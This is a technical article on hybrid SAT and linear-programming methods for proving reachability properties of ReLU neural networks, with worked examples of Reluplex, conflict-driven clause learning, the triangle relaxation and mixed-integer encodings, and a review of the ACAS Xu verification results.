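# Hybrid SAT and linear-programming solvers for ReLU network reachability

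## The reachability question and the parts of a hybrid solver

A ReLU network is a neural network whose only non-linear part is the rectified linear unit, the function max(0, a), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others unchanged. Neural network verification tries to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in some range, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. For ReLU networks, this task has two parts. Once we know which neurons are on, the network is a linear function, and linear programming (LP), the standard technique for optimising under linear constraints, can answer linear questions about it. Finding out which neurons can be on together is a search over yes/no choices, and researchers have spent decades building programs that do this kind of search well, called SAT (Boolean satisfiability) solvers.

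Hybrid solvers combine SAT solving with linear programming (LP). *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) describes an early one, Planet. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) describes a later one, NeuralSAT, which supplements LP with methods that compute bounds using less computation.

### From a property to a query

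A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and adds a constant, its bias, to get a number a. It then applies the ReLU function, so its output is h = max(0, a). Output neurons usually skip the ReLU step. The convolutional layers of image classifiers also fit this description because, as Ehlers notes, they compute weighted sums that share some of their weights.

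A query consists of such a network, linear limits on its inputs and a linear condition on its outputs. The question is whether at least one allowed input produces an output that meets the condition. If so, the answer is "reachable", which solvers print as "sat" (satisfiable). If no such input exists, it is "unreachable", or "unsat". *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines satisfiability in this sense. VNN-LIB is the common file format for queries, and many verifiers use it in the annual competition VNN-COMP. A query in this format is a list of assertions about the network's inputs and outputs, and it is satisfiable when some choice of input values makes all of them true.

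People usually want a guarantee, which *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) expresses as an implication: if the input lies in a set X, then the output lies in a set Y. The corresponding query is whether any input in X violates this by producing an output outside Y. For example, Duong and colleagues describe a rule for an aircraft collision-avoidance network, under which a certain output stays below a threshold if the intruder is distant and much slower than one's own aircraft. The query is whether the output can reach the threshold under those same conditions. The desired answer is "unsat", which proves the rule.

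Robustness works the same way, except that the property can be violated in several ways. Suppose a classifier assigns an image to class i, and the requirement is that no image close to it gets a different class. "Close" can mean that every pixel stays within some small distance ε of its original value, which is a set of linear constraints. The requirement is violated if output 1 is at least as large as output i, or output 2 is, and so on. Because the "or" can't be written as a single linear condition, the simple remedy is to run one query for each other class. A classifier of handwritten digits needs nine queries, and the image is robust if none of the nine violations is reachable. Ehlers also mentions building the "or" into the network itself as an extra output neuron.

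A verifier is sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does. It is complete if it also never gives up with "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. The hybrid solvers aim at both, given enough time and exact arithmetic. Exact arithmetic matters because many solvers treat the network as a function on the real numbers, while the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic and rounds at every step, so a proof about the real-valued function does not strictly carry over to the deployed network. Roy and colleagues require users to declare a query explicitly as real-valued, which lets the solver ignore rounding and records the risk. A "sat" answer is easier to trust than an "unsat" one because it comes with an input that anyone can run through the actual network.

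### Phases, and a small example

A ReLU neuron is active when its pre-activation a is positive, and it then outputs a. It is inactive when a is negative, and it then outputs zero. At a = 0 both cases give zero, so either can be used. Whether a neuron is active or inactive is called its phase. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes each ReLU as a logical disjunction: either a ≤ 0 and h = 0, or a > 0 and h = a. All the difficulty of a query comes from these disjunctions. A phase pattern is an assignment of phases to some or all of the neurons, and a full pattern covers every neuron. With a full pattern, only linear constraints remain: the limits on the inputs, the output condition, the equations for the neurons, and one inequality per ReLU that restricts the network input to the region where the neuron has its assigned phase.

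An LP solver then takes the linear inequalities and a linear objective, and returns the best point that satisfies the inequalities or reports that none exists. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for this, but Ehlers notes that the older simplex algorithm is often faster in practice despite its exponential worst-case running time.

The following network, which comes from Duong and colleagues, is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between −2 and 2, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output y:

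```
a1 = -0.5*x1 + 0.5*x2 + 1      h1 = max(0, a1)
a2 =      x1 +     x2 - 1      h2 = max(0, a2)

y  = -h1 + h2 - 1
```

The query is whether y can be at least −0.25. Two neurons have four full phase patterns, so solving four LPs answers it. Each LP maximises y over the inputs that fit one pattern.

| h1 | h2 | y within this pattern | largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 3 | −0.5, at x1 = 1, x2 = 2 |
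| active | inactive | 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 − 2 | −1, for instance at x1 = 1, x2 = −1 |
| inactive | inactive | −1 | −1 |
| inactive | active | no allowed input | none |

No input produces the pattern in the last row, whatever the condition on the output. If h1 is inactive, then a1 ≤ 0, which rearranges to x1 − x2 ≥ 2. If h2 is active, then x1 + x2 ≥ 1. Adding the two inequalities gives 2·x1 ≥ 3, so x1 would have to be at least 1.5, but its upper limit is 1. In the other three patterns, y never exceeds −0.5, so the answer to the query is unreachable.

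The lines a1 = 0 and a2 = 0 divide the input plane into four regions, and the network is linear on each. Only three of these regions appear inside the allowed rectangle because the lines cross just outside it, at x1 = 1.5, x2 = −0.5.

### How hard the problem is

Each additional ReLU doubles the number of full activation patterns to enumerate, so a network with 100 ReLUs has 2^100 of them. There is almost certainly no method that avoids this exponential growth in work in every case.

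The problem belongs to NP, the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The obvious certificate for "reachable" is the input itself, and Katz and colleagues, who developed the Reluplex solver, argued along these lines in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, noticed a gap in this argument, because nobody had shown that a suitable input, which is a list of real numbers, can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. They used the phases as the certificate instead. Their procedure guesses one bit per ReLU, writes down the linear program for that pattern, and solves it in polynomial time. If the query is reachable, the phases of any witness input are a correct guess. Conversely, if some guess leads to a feasible program, its solution contains a witness.

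The repair also shows that the original idea works. As Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, a short input witness does exist, because a feasible linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution of polynomial size. They also draw a consequence that is more useful for solver design. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, the whole problem is solvable in polynomial time, however many inputs and purely linear neurons the network has. With no ReLUs, a single LP is enough. The exponential running time comes from choosing the phases, so a method that spares the solver some of these choices can reduce it.

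The problem is also NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. The proofs encode 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas with three literals per clause, as a network. Sälzer and Lange prove hardness even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and separately for networks whose weights and biases all come from just three values, one negative, one zero and one positive. Since the problem is also in NP, it is NP-complete. The opposite question, whether a guarantee holds for all inputs, is coNP-complete, as Bollig shows for a somewhat wider class of properties.

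Recent work studies deep networks with very narrow layers, which the older proofs did not cover because those proofs use at least one neuron for each Boolean variable. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that verification is NP-complete even with a single input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer. Verification takes polynomial time with one neuron per layer, and its complexity at widths two and three remains open. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) also proves NP-completeness at width four, for networks with convex sets of allowed inputs and outputs, by unrolling a network that simulates a Turing machine for a limited number of steps.

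A small number of inputs helps somewhat more. As the example suggests, many phase patterns fit no input. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) cites the standard bound that, with d inputs and k hidden layers of at most n neurons, the number of linear regions grows no faster than n^(k·d). With two or three inputs and a shallow network, a solver can visit every region. For an image with hundreds of pixels, the bound is too large to be useful. The paper's main result is that no algorithm can do fundamentally better if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true (the widely held conjecture that 3-SAT has no sub-exponential algorithm), because for a fixed number of layers the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to d.

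Sälzer and Lange are right that practical networks easily meet the structural conditions of their proofs. But the proofs give worst-case results about networks deliberately built to encode logical formulas, and a trained network need not behave like one. SAT is also NP-complete, yet SAT solvers can handle many large real-world problems, which Duong and colleagues find encouraging. Like others who take the hybrid approach, they are betting that a solver can rule out most phase patterns without checking each one.

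### Bounds and the triangle relaxation

The fastest way to rule out patterns is to compute a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's a. Interval arithmetic does this layer by layer, using for each weight whichever extreme value of its input makes the sum smallest or largest. If l is zero or more, the neuron must be active, and if u is zero or less, it must be inactive. In either case the neuron has an implied phase, which the solver doesn't need to guess. In the example, a1 lies between −0.5 and 2.5, and a2 between −4 and 2. Both ranges include both negative and positive values, so interval arithmetic doesn't determine either neuron's phase.

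Interval arithmetic does not settle the query either. From h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≤ 2 it gives y ≤ 1, well above −0.25. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, although they have the same inputs. It combines h1 = 0 with h2 = 2, which no input yields together.

An LP does not forget this, but it cannot handle the bend in the ReLU function, so the bend has to go. Ehlers replaces each ReLU with three linear inequalities:

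- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ a
- h ≤ u·(a − l)/(u − l)

On a plot of h against a, these cut out a triangle. Its two lower sides are the ReLU function between l and u, and its upper side is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The triangle contains every true pair of a and h, along with some false ones. It is the smallest convex region that does so, since any such region must contain the two end points and the bend. A linear relaxation is a set of linear constraints that allows all true behaviours of the network and possibly some false ones. If the relaxation of a query is infeasible, the query is unreachable, and the solver has proved this with one LP and no phase choices. If the relaxation is feasible, the query may be reachable or unreachable.

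For the second neuron of the example the upper side of the triangle is h2 ≤ (a2 + 4)/3. Maximising y over both triangles gives y = 0, at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. At that point a2 is −1, so the real h2 is zero and the real y is −1, but the triangle allows h2 = 1. The relaxation improves the bound on y from 1 to 0, the truth is −0.5, and the query asks about −0.25. So the relaxation leaves it open. (Duong and colleagues ask of this network whether y can exceed 0, and for that milder question the relaxation alone would have been enough.)

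Fixing a phase shrinks a triangle to one straight piece of the ReLU function, which also tightens the relaxation everywhere else because the constraints share variables. In the example, once the solver guesses the phase of h2, it doesn't need to guess the phase of h1. Larger networks need more guesses, sometimes very many, and the order of the guesses matters. Solving an LP at every step gives good bounds but takes time, so many verifiers prefer bound propagation, which pushes intervals or simple linear expressions through the layers without an LP solver. Bound propagation is faster, but its bounds are usually looser.

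### How a SAT solver learns from a dead end

A SAT solver looks for an assignment of Boolean variables that makes every clause in a formula true. A clause is a set of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The solver builds the assignment step by step. When no variable's value is forced, it makes a decision by guessing the value of an unassigned variable. It then applies unit propagation, which makes the last literal in a clause true if all the others are false. Each decision starts a new numbered level, and variables assigned by propagation belong to the level at which they were assigned. Eventually the solver has either assigned every variable or reached a conflict, which is a clause whose literals are all false.

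The original procedure of the early 1960s, known as DPLL after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, responds to a conflict by going back and trying the other value of a recent decision. Modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which first works out why the conflict happened. Duong and colleagues illustrate it with four clauses:

- c1: not-v1 or v2
- c2: not-v1 or v3 or v5
- c3: not-v2 or v4
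- c4: not-v3 or not-v4

Suppose the solver made v5 false at level 3, decided some unrelated variables at levels 4 and 5, and tries setting v1 to true at level 6. Clause c1 then forces v2 to be true, and c3 forces v4 to be true. In c2, not-v1 and v5 are both false, so v3 must be true. This causes a conflict, because c4 does not allow v3 and v4 to both be true.

To find the cause of the conflict, the solver works backward through these steps with the resolution rule. If one clause contains a variable and another contains its negation, the rule drops that variable and joins everything else in the two clauses with "or". The result follows logically from the two clauses. The last variable to receive a value was v3, because of c2, so the solver first resolves the violated clause c4 with c2 and gets "not-v4 or not-v1 or v5". It then resolves this clause with c3, the reason for v4, and gets "not-v2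 or not-v1 or v5". Finally, it resolves that clause with c1, the reason for v2, and gets "not-v1 or v5".

It stops here because only one literal, not-v1, still comes from level 6. The new clause, called a conflict clause, rules out v1 being true while v5 is false. The decisions at levels 4 and 5 do not appear in it because they did not contribute to the failure. The solver therefore goes back past them to level 3, the second-highest level in the learned clause, in a step called backjumping. At level 3, v5 is still false, so the learned clause has one literal left and unit propagation immediately makes v1 false.

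Plain DPLL would also have ended up with v1 false at this point, but that result would depend on the decisions at levels 4 and 5. When the search changes one of them, it can try v1 true again and repeat the whole failure. The learned clause, by contrast, stays in force for the rest of the run.

Solvers occasionally discard all their decisions and restart, since a bad guess near the start can trap the search in a large, fruitless region. They keep the learned clauses, which are logical consequences of the problem and do not depend on the guesses. Duong and colleagues argue that restarts would do little for verifiers that learn no clauses, because they would only change the order of their guesses and carry nothing forward.

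### The division of labour in DPLL(T)

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver couples a SAT solver to a solver for another theory, such as linear arithmetic. The standard scheme for this is DPLL(T), where T stands for the theory. For a ReLU network, the SAT solver has one Boolean variable per ReLU, true for active and false for inactive. It handles decisions, unit propagation, learned clauses, backjumps and restarts, and has no access to the weights or inputs. The theory solver holds the network and the query. It receives the current, usually partial, phase pattern and checks whether the linear constraints still have a solution, without doing any searching itself.

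If the phases chosen so far cannot occur together, the theory solver returns a conflicting set of them, which the SAT solver turns into a conflict clause. If they can, the tighter bounds may still force the phases of other neurons. The theory solver returns these as implied phases, a step called theory propagation, and the SAT solver continues with its next decision. If a pattern that assigns a phase to every neuron passes the check, the query is reachable and the LP solution contains an input that shows this. If a conflict depends on no decisions, no pattern can work and the query is unreachable.

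In principle, any SMT solver with linear arithmetic can do this, starting from Bollig's disjunctions. But Ehlers reports that general-purpose solvers find such instances very hard in practice, because they must try a great many phase combinations before reaching an answer. A disjunction adds no linear constraint until the solver has picked one of its halves. The triangles are therefore added to constrain every undecided neuron from the start.

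The textbook example above came with four clauses, but a network comes with none about its phases, so the Boolean solver in NeuralSAT starts from clauses like "v3 or not-v3", which are always true. Every clause that prunes the search must come from a failed check by the theory solver, and clauses that mention fewer phases prune more. In the small example, three constraints were enough to make the pattern impossible: h1 inactive, h2 active and x1 ≤ 1. Constraints in a linear system that contradict each other on their own form an infeasible subset, and this one yields the clause "h1 active or h2 inactive". If those two neurons were in the first layer of a network with 100 ReLUs, the same clause would rule out a quarter of all 2^100 patterns, while a clause listing the phases of all 100 neurons would rule out only one.

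## Reluplex: a simplex solver extended with ReLU constraints

### The direct encoding and its first trials

The most direct way to put a query to an SMT solver is to write every ReLU as Bollig's disjunction over linear real arithmetic. SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, has an if-then-else construct that does this in one line per neuron:

```
(assert (= h (ite (>= a 0) a 0)))
```

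The user needs only an off-the-shelf solver. In their survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018), Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues date the algorithmic verification of neural networks to 2010, when Pulina and Tacchella tried a solver of this kind, HySAT, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. Their neurons used the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, instead of the ReLU. Linear arithmetic cannot express that curve, so they covered it with boxes. The curve's slope is at most 1/4, so a box of width p needs a height of only p/4. If the boxed network's output always stays within a given range, so does the real network's. If HySAT finds a violation, the program runs that input through the real network. If the violation is an artefact of the boxes, the program makes p smaller and tries again.

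The test network had three hidden neurons and predicted one coordinate of a robot arm's tip from six joint angles. In all the training data, this coordinate lay within 0.35 metres of zero. Pulina and Tacchella proved in about six seconds that the network's output stays within 0.575 metres of zero, and they found real violations of a 0.55-metre limit. Greater precision made solving much slower. For an easy limit of 0.65 metres, HySAT needed 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05, and almost 27 hours with p = 0.005. The formula grew from 2,501 clauses to 443,400, because at the finest setting a single neuron takes more than 2,000 boxes and each box adds a case for the solver to consider.

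In a follow-up, Pulina and Tacchella (2012) extensively compared the SMT solvers of the day on problems of this type, which they called an outstanding challenge for such solvers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the networks in these trials had at most 20 hidden neurons. Ehlers cites a 2015 attempt in which 26 nodes were already difficult for an SMT solver extended for the purpose.

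ReLU networks do not need the boxes, because the ReLU function consists of two straight pieces. Each ReLU still has two phases, though, and Katz and colleagues report that solvers given the direct encoding hit the exponential worst case in practice too. The researchers therefore chose to avoid passing most of the ReLUs to the SAT solver.

### Simplex with ReLUs that may be wrong for a while

Reluplex (short for "ReLU with simplex") extends the theory solver to handle one new kind of constraint besides linear ones, ReLU(a, h), which is true exactly when h = max(0, a). Each neuron has two variables, a in the equations that link it to the previous layer and h in the equations that link it to the next. Only the ReLU constraint links a to h. If the solver temporarily ignores the ReLU constraints, the remaining problem is linear, and simplex can handle it.

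Simplex keeps a lower bound, an upper bound and a current value for every variable. It also keeps a tableau, a set of equations that each express one "basic" variable in terms of the "non-basic" ones. In an update, the solver changes the value of a non-basic variable directly and recalculates the basic variables from the equations. To change a basic variable that is out of bounds, the solver first performs a pivot, rearranging that variable's equation so that it becomes non-basic and one of the non-basic variables becomes basic. The current values always satisfy the equations, but they may violate the bounds until the solver has repaired the violations one by one.

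Reluplex tolerates broken ReLU pairs in the same way. To repair one, it can set h to max(0, a) or, if h is not negative, set a to h. If both variables are basic, it pivots one of them first. Katz and colleagues repaired ReLUs only when every variable was within its bounds.

Their example is a network with one input, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases:

```
a1 =  x      h1 = max(0, a1)
a2 = -x      h2 = max(0, a2)

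y  = h1 + h2
```

These equations compute the absolute value of x, which is just x for the inputs allowed here. The query lets x range from 0 to 1 and asks whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1. For the tableau, Reluplex adds three auxiliary variables, all with a lower and an upper bound of zero:

```
s1 = -x + a1
s2 =  x + a2
s3 = -h1 - h2 + y
```

Every variable starts at zero, and the run takes five steps.

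| Step | x | a1 | h1 | a2 | h2 | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | s3 is 0.5 |
| pivot s3 with h1, reset s3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | h1 is not max(0, a1) |
| repair the pair: raise a1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | s1 is 0.5 |
| pivot s1 with x, reset s1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | s2 is 0.5 |
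| pivot s2 with a2, reset s2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

Raising y to 0.5 also raised s3, which has to be zero. Since s3 is basic, the solver cannot reset it directly, so the first pivot rearranges the third equation to h1 = −h2 + y − s3, which makes s3 non-basic. Setting s3 back to zero then raises h1 to 0.5. All bounds now hold, but the first neuron outputs 0.5 while its pre-activation is 0. The solver repairs this by raising a1 to 0.5, and two more pivots update x and a2. The second neuron needs no repair, because its output of zero is correct for a pre-activation of −0.5. The solver finds the query reachable, with x = 0.5 as the witness, without guessing either neuron's phase.

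### Tightening bounds, and splitting when repairs keep failing

The solver can also derive new bounds from the tableau by applying interval arithmetic to whatever equations the pivots have produced. Because it isn't limited to working layer by layer, bounds on the output can also tighten bounds on earlier layers.

In the example, the bounds on x and y imply the phases of both neurons. The input x lies between 0 and 1, so a2 = −x cannot be positive, which makes the second neuron inactive and h2 zero. The output y must be at least 0.5, so h1 = y − h2 must also be at least 0.5, which makes the first neuron active.

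Ordinary simplex solvers tighten bounds sparingly because it takes time. Katz and colleagues found it worth the time, because each ReLU that the bounds show to be active or inactive is one the solver might otherwise have to split on. They tightened one variable's bounds after every pivot and went through the entire tableau every few thousand pivots. They found that after the solver had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined all the others.

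Some splits remain necessary because repairs can repeat without reaching a solution. Reluplex counts the repairs to each pair and splits on a neuron when its count reaches five, a threshold the developers chose by experiment. The split creates two cases, one with the added bound a ≤ 0 and the other with a ≥ 0.

The original example ends before any split, but a small change to the query can bring one about. Let x range from −0.25 to 0.25, and ask whether y can reach 0.4. The true maximum is 0.25. Suppose the solver has derived bounds from the limits on x, but has not yet used y ≥ 0.4 to tighten h1 and h2. It then knows only that h1 and h2 are at most 0.25 each, which allows y to be 0.5, and neither phase is implied. Repairing one pair keeps breaking something else, since no solution exists. Eventually the solver splits on the first neuron:

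- If it is inactive, h1 is zero, so y equals h2 and cannot exceed 0.25.
- If it is active, x is at least zero. Then a2 is at most zero, h2 is zero, and y equals h1, which cannot exceed 0.25 either.

Both cases fail, so the queried output is unreachable. The solver never had to split on the second neuron. In a network this small, tightening bounds backward from the output would have made even the one split unnecessary. It would have shown that h1 and h2 must each be at least 0.15, so both neurons must be active, which would require x to be both positive and negative.

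Reluplex uses splitting on demand, an extension of DPLL(T). In basic DPLL(T), the SAT solver only makes case distinctions that are in the formula from the start. Splitting on demand lets the theory solver request a new one during the search, which the SAT solver then manages like any other decision. A neuron whose repairs succeed never becomes a Boolean decision.

The limit on repairs also guarantees that the search ends, provided the solver uses a standard rule to keep simplex from pivoting forever. In the worst case, Reluplex splits on every ReLU and solves one linear problem per full phase pattern, as the direct encoding does. Katz and colleagues prove that their rules are sound and complete, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic.

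### From a failed row to a conflict clause

When simplex fails, the equation on which it fails already contains the reason. In the inactive case above, the relevant row of the tableau is

```
y = h1 + h2 + s3
```

The query requires y ≥ 0.4. On the right-hand side, h1 is at most 0 because of the split, h2 is at most 0.25, and s3 is at most 0. All three are at their upper bounds and y is still too small. Simplex therefore reports infeasibility, as it does whenever a basic variable is outside its bounds and no variable in its row can move in a direction that would help.

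For a basic variable that is too small, the explanation consists of its own lower bound, the upper bounds of the variables with positive coefficients in the row, and the lower bounds of those with negative coefficients. Together with the tableau equations, these bounds form an infeasible subset. Every bound is needed, because removing any one would let its variable move until the row was satisfied. The solver gets this subset from the failed check, without solving another LP.

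An SMT solver can turn the explanation into a conflict clause by tracing each bound to its origin. Here the bound on y comes from the query, the bound on s3 from the encoding, and the bound on h2 from the limits on x. Only h1 ≤ 0 depends on a decision, so the clause is the single literal "the first neuron is active", which holds for the rest of the search. The active case then fails without any decision, which proves the query unreachable.

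Tracing is harder when the solver has derived a bound by tightening, because it must go back through the row that produced the bound and perhaps through several earlier rows. Each row can add phases to the clause, which weakens it.

Reluplex, as published in 2017, used this kind of analysis to decide how far to backtrack. Katz and colleagues give the example of a solver that has made eight splits when a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound. If the contradiction follows from split five but is only detected now, the solver can undo splits eight, seven and six at once, as in CDCL backjumping. However, they describe no conflict clauses that the solver keeps after the jump, and they list more advanced conflict analysis as future work. Researchers later added clause learning to Marabou, the successor of Reluplex.

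### The ACAS Xu experiments of 2017

The main test case was an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had relied on a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, and its developers were exploring replacing it with neural networks that fit into three megabytes. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. The five inputs describe the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

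Katz and colleagues checked ten properties by searching for violations, so "unreachable" means the property holds. Times and splits are totals over the networks for which the solver returned an answer.

| Property | Networks | Can it be violated? | Time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score of "clear" stays under a threshold | 45 | unreachable for 41, timeout for 4 | 110 h | 1,522,384 |
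| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | reachable for 35, unreachable for 1 | 23 h | 372,903 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | unreachable | 7.8 h | 52,080 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | unreachable | 3.5 h | 23,940 |
| 5. Intruder near, coming from the left: "strong right" | 1 | unreachable | 5.4 h | 58,914 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | unreachable | 50 h | 548,496 |
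| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timeout | – | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | reachable | 11 h | 116,697 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | unreachable | 28 h | 227,002 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | unreachable | 5.5 h | 88,520 |

In 2017, Reluplex gave an answer for 166 of the 171 combinations of property and network. The networks had 300 ReLUs each, making them more than ten times the size of those in earlier SMT trials. The leading tools now solve the whole ACAS Xu benchmark.

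The split counts support splitting late. For the first property, Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per solved network, whereas 300 ReLUs have 2^300 full phase patterns. Even the deepest search, for the eighth property, had only 69 splits active at once. Still, Reluplex took more than two and a half hours on average per solved network for the first property, and it could not solve the seventh, which covers almost the entire input space.

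Two of the properties were false. The developers judged the violations of property 2 acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The violation of property 8 was a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table. There had already been signs of it in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network.

Reluplex can take much longer when the input region is larger. In a robustness test on one of the networks, Katz and colleagues took five input points and asked whether changing each input by at most δ could change the advisory. For one point, Reluplex proved that the advisory could not change at any δ they tried, but the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025 and about four hours at 0.1. This is probably because wider input ranges give looser bounds, which determine the phases of fewer ReLUs.

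Rounding errors could make any of Reluplex's "unreachable" answers wrong, because it calculates with floating-point numbers. SMT solvers usually use exact fractions, but these are at least ten times slower, and a large network can require millions of pivots. Reluplex measures the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilds the tableau from the original equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Most of the runs needed two rebuilds or fewer. The developers acknowledge that these checks and rebuilds make wrong answers less likely but do not rule them out.

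The Reluplex paper also compares the solver with four SMT solvers and with Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs. The test used eight simple queries on two of the networks, each to determine whether some output can reach a given value, with a limit of four hours per query. CVC4 and Z3 solved none of them. Yices solved two, in 1 and 37 seconds, and MathSAT solved the same two in 34 minutes and 2.7 hours. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds and the slowest in 93.

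This test had only eight queries, all reachable, so it doesn't measure how well the solvers prove that a violation is impossible. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to exact arithmetic and the lack of direct support for ReLUs, but the test cannot separate the two causes. The comparison with Gurobi is more informative about splitting because Gurobi, like Reluplex, uses floating-point arithmetic. According to its logs, Gurobi was fast whenever it could avoid case splits and timed out otherwise. But its encoding used one very large constant for all neurons instead of each neuron's own bounds. This makes the linear relaxation very loose, so the test probably understates what integer programming can do.

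## Linear and mixed-integer programming without a SAT solver

### One binary variable per neuron

The Gurobi runs in the Reluplex comparison used no SAT solver. Gurobi received each query as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

A verifier that solves only the LP of the triangle relaxation is fast but incomplete, and the bounds it proves can be loose. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed the smallest change that makes a small network misclassify a handwritten digit, and compared it with the lower bounds that incomplete verifiers could prove. When they measured a change by its largest effect on any pixel, the best bound was less than half the true value.

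A MILP represents the phases with one extra variable d per neuron, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. For a neuron whose pre-activation a lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the constraints are:

```
h >= 0
h >= a
h <= a - l*(1 - d)
h <= u*d
d is 0 or 1
```

When d = 1, the third line becomes h ≤ a, so h = a, and the first line then gives a ≥ 0. When d = 0, the fourth line makes h = 0, and the second then gives a ≤ 0. In each case the other upper limit on h has no effect. A neuron with an implied phase needs no d, because a single equation, h = a or h = 0, describes it. These constraints, together with the input limits and the output condition, have a solution exactly when the query is reachable. This is called the big-M encoding because many versions replace −l and u with one large constant M.

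MILP solvers use branch-and-bound. The solver first lets every d take any value between 0 and 1 and solves the resulting LP. If the LP has no solution, the query is unreachable. If the solution sets every d to 0 or 1, the query is reachable. Otherwise, the solver picks a d with a fractional value, creates one subproblem with d = 0 and another with d = 1, and repeats the process on each. The subproblems are the nodes of a search tree.

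### The triangle inside the encoding

The first LP in this search is the triangle relaxation, as Tjeng and colleagues note. To see why, let d be any number from 0 to 1. Multiply h ≤ u·d by −l, multiply h ≤ a − l·(1 − d) by u, and add the results. Both factors are positive, and d cancels:

```
     -l*h <= -l*u*d
      u*h <=  u*a - l*u + l*u*d
(u - l)*h <=  u*(a - l)
```

Dividing by u − l gives the upper side of the triangle. Conversely, every point in the triangle satisfies all the constraints when d = h/u.

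In the running example, the triangle relaxation left the query open, with a maximum of y = 0 where the query asks about −0.25. The LP solution has a2 = −1 and h2 = 1, and the constraints allow this combination only if d2 is exactly 0.5. The first neuron has a1 = h1 = 0, which fits either phase. The solver therefore branches on d2:

- If d2 = 0, h2 is zero, so y = −h1 − 1, which is at most −1.
- If d2 = 1, h2 equals a2. Since h1 is at least a1, y is at most 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 3, which is at most −0.5.

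Both values are below −0.25, so the query is unreachable. The solver needed three LPs and never branched on d1.

Loose bounds weaken the first LP. If the encoding uses −M and M for the second neuron instead of −4 and 2, the upper side of its triangle becomes h2 ≤ (a2 + M)/2. With M = 4, the smallest constant that covers both bounds, the maximum of y in the first LP rises from 0 to 0.5. With M = 100, it rises to 48.5. This does little harm here, because fixing d2 removes the slack for any M. But in a network with hundreds of undecided neurons, every neuron the solver has not yet fixed adds such slack, and the solver may have to fix many of them before it can close a case. Loose bounds also leave neurons undecided that tighter bounds would settle.

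A very large M causes numerical trouble too. MILP solvers accept a value as an integer if it is close enough to one. If a solver treats d = 0.00001 as zero and M is a million, a supposedly inactive neuron can output 10.

### Lomuscio and Maganti's reachability programs

Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, used the big-M encoding with one constant for the whole network. They proved that if linear constraints define both the input set and the output set, the output set is reachable from the input set if and only if the corresponding program is feasible. They call it a linear program, although the binary variables make it a MILP.

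To keep rounding errors from causing false "unreachable" answers, Lomuscio and Maganti gave each neuron's equations a slack variable and had Gurobi minimise the total slack. They accepted a solution if the total was at most one millionth, or one ten-thousandth for networks with binary inputs. An accepted solution may therefore not satisfy the equations exactly, but it can be checked by running the input through the network.

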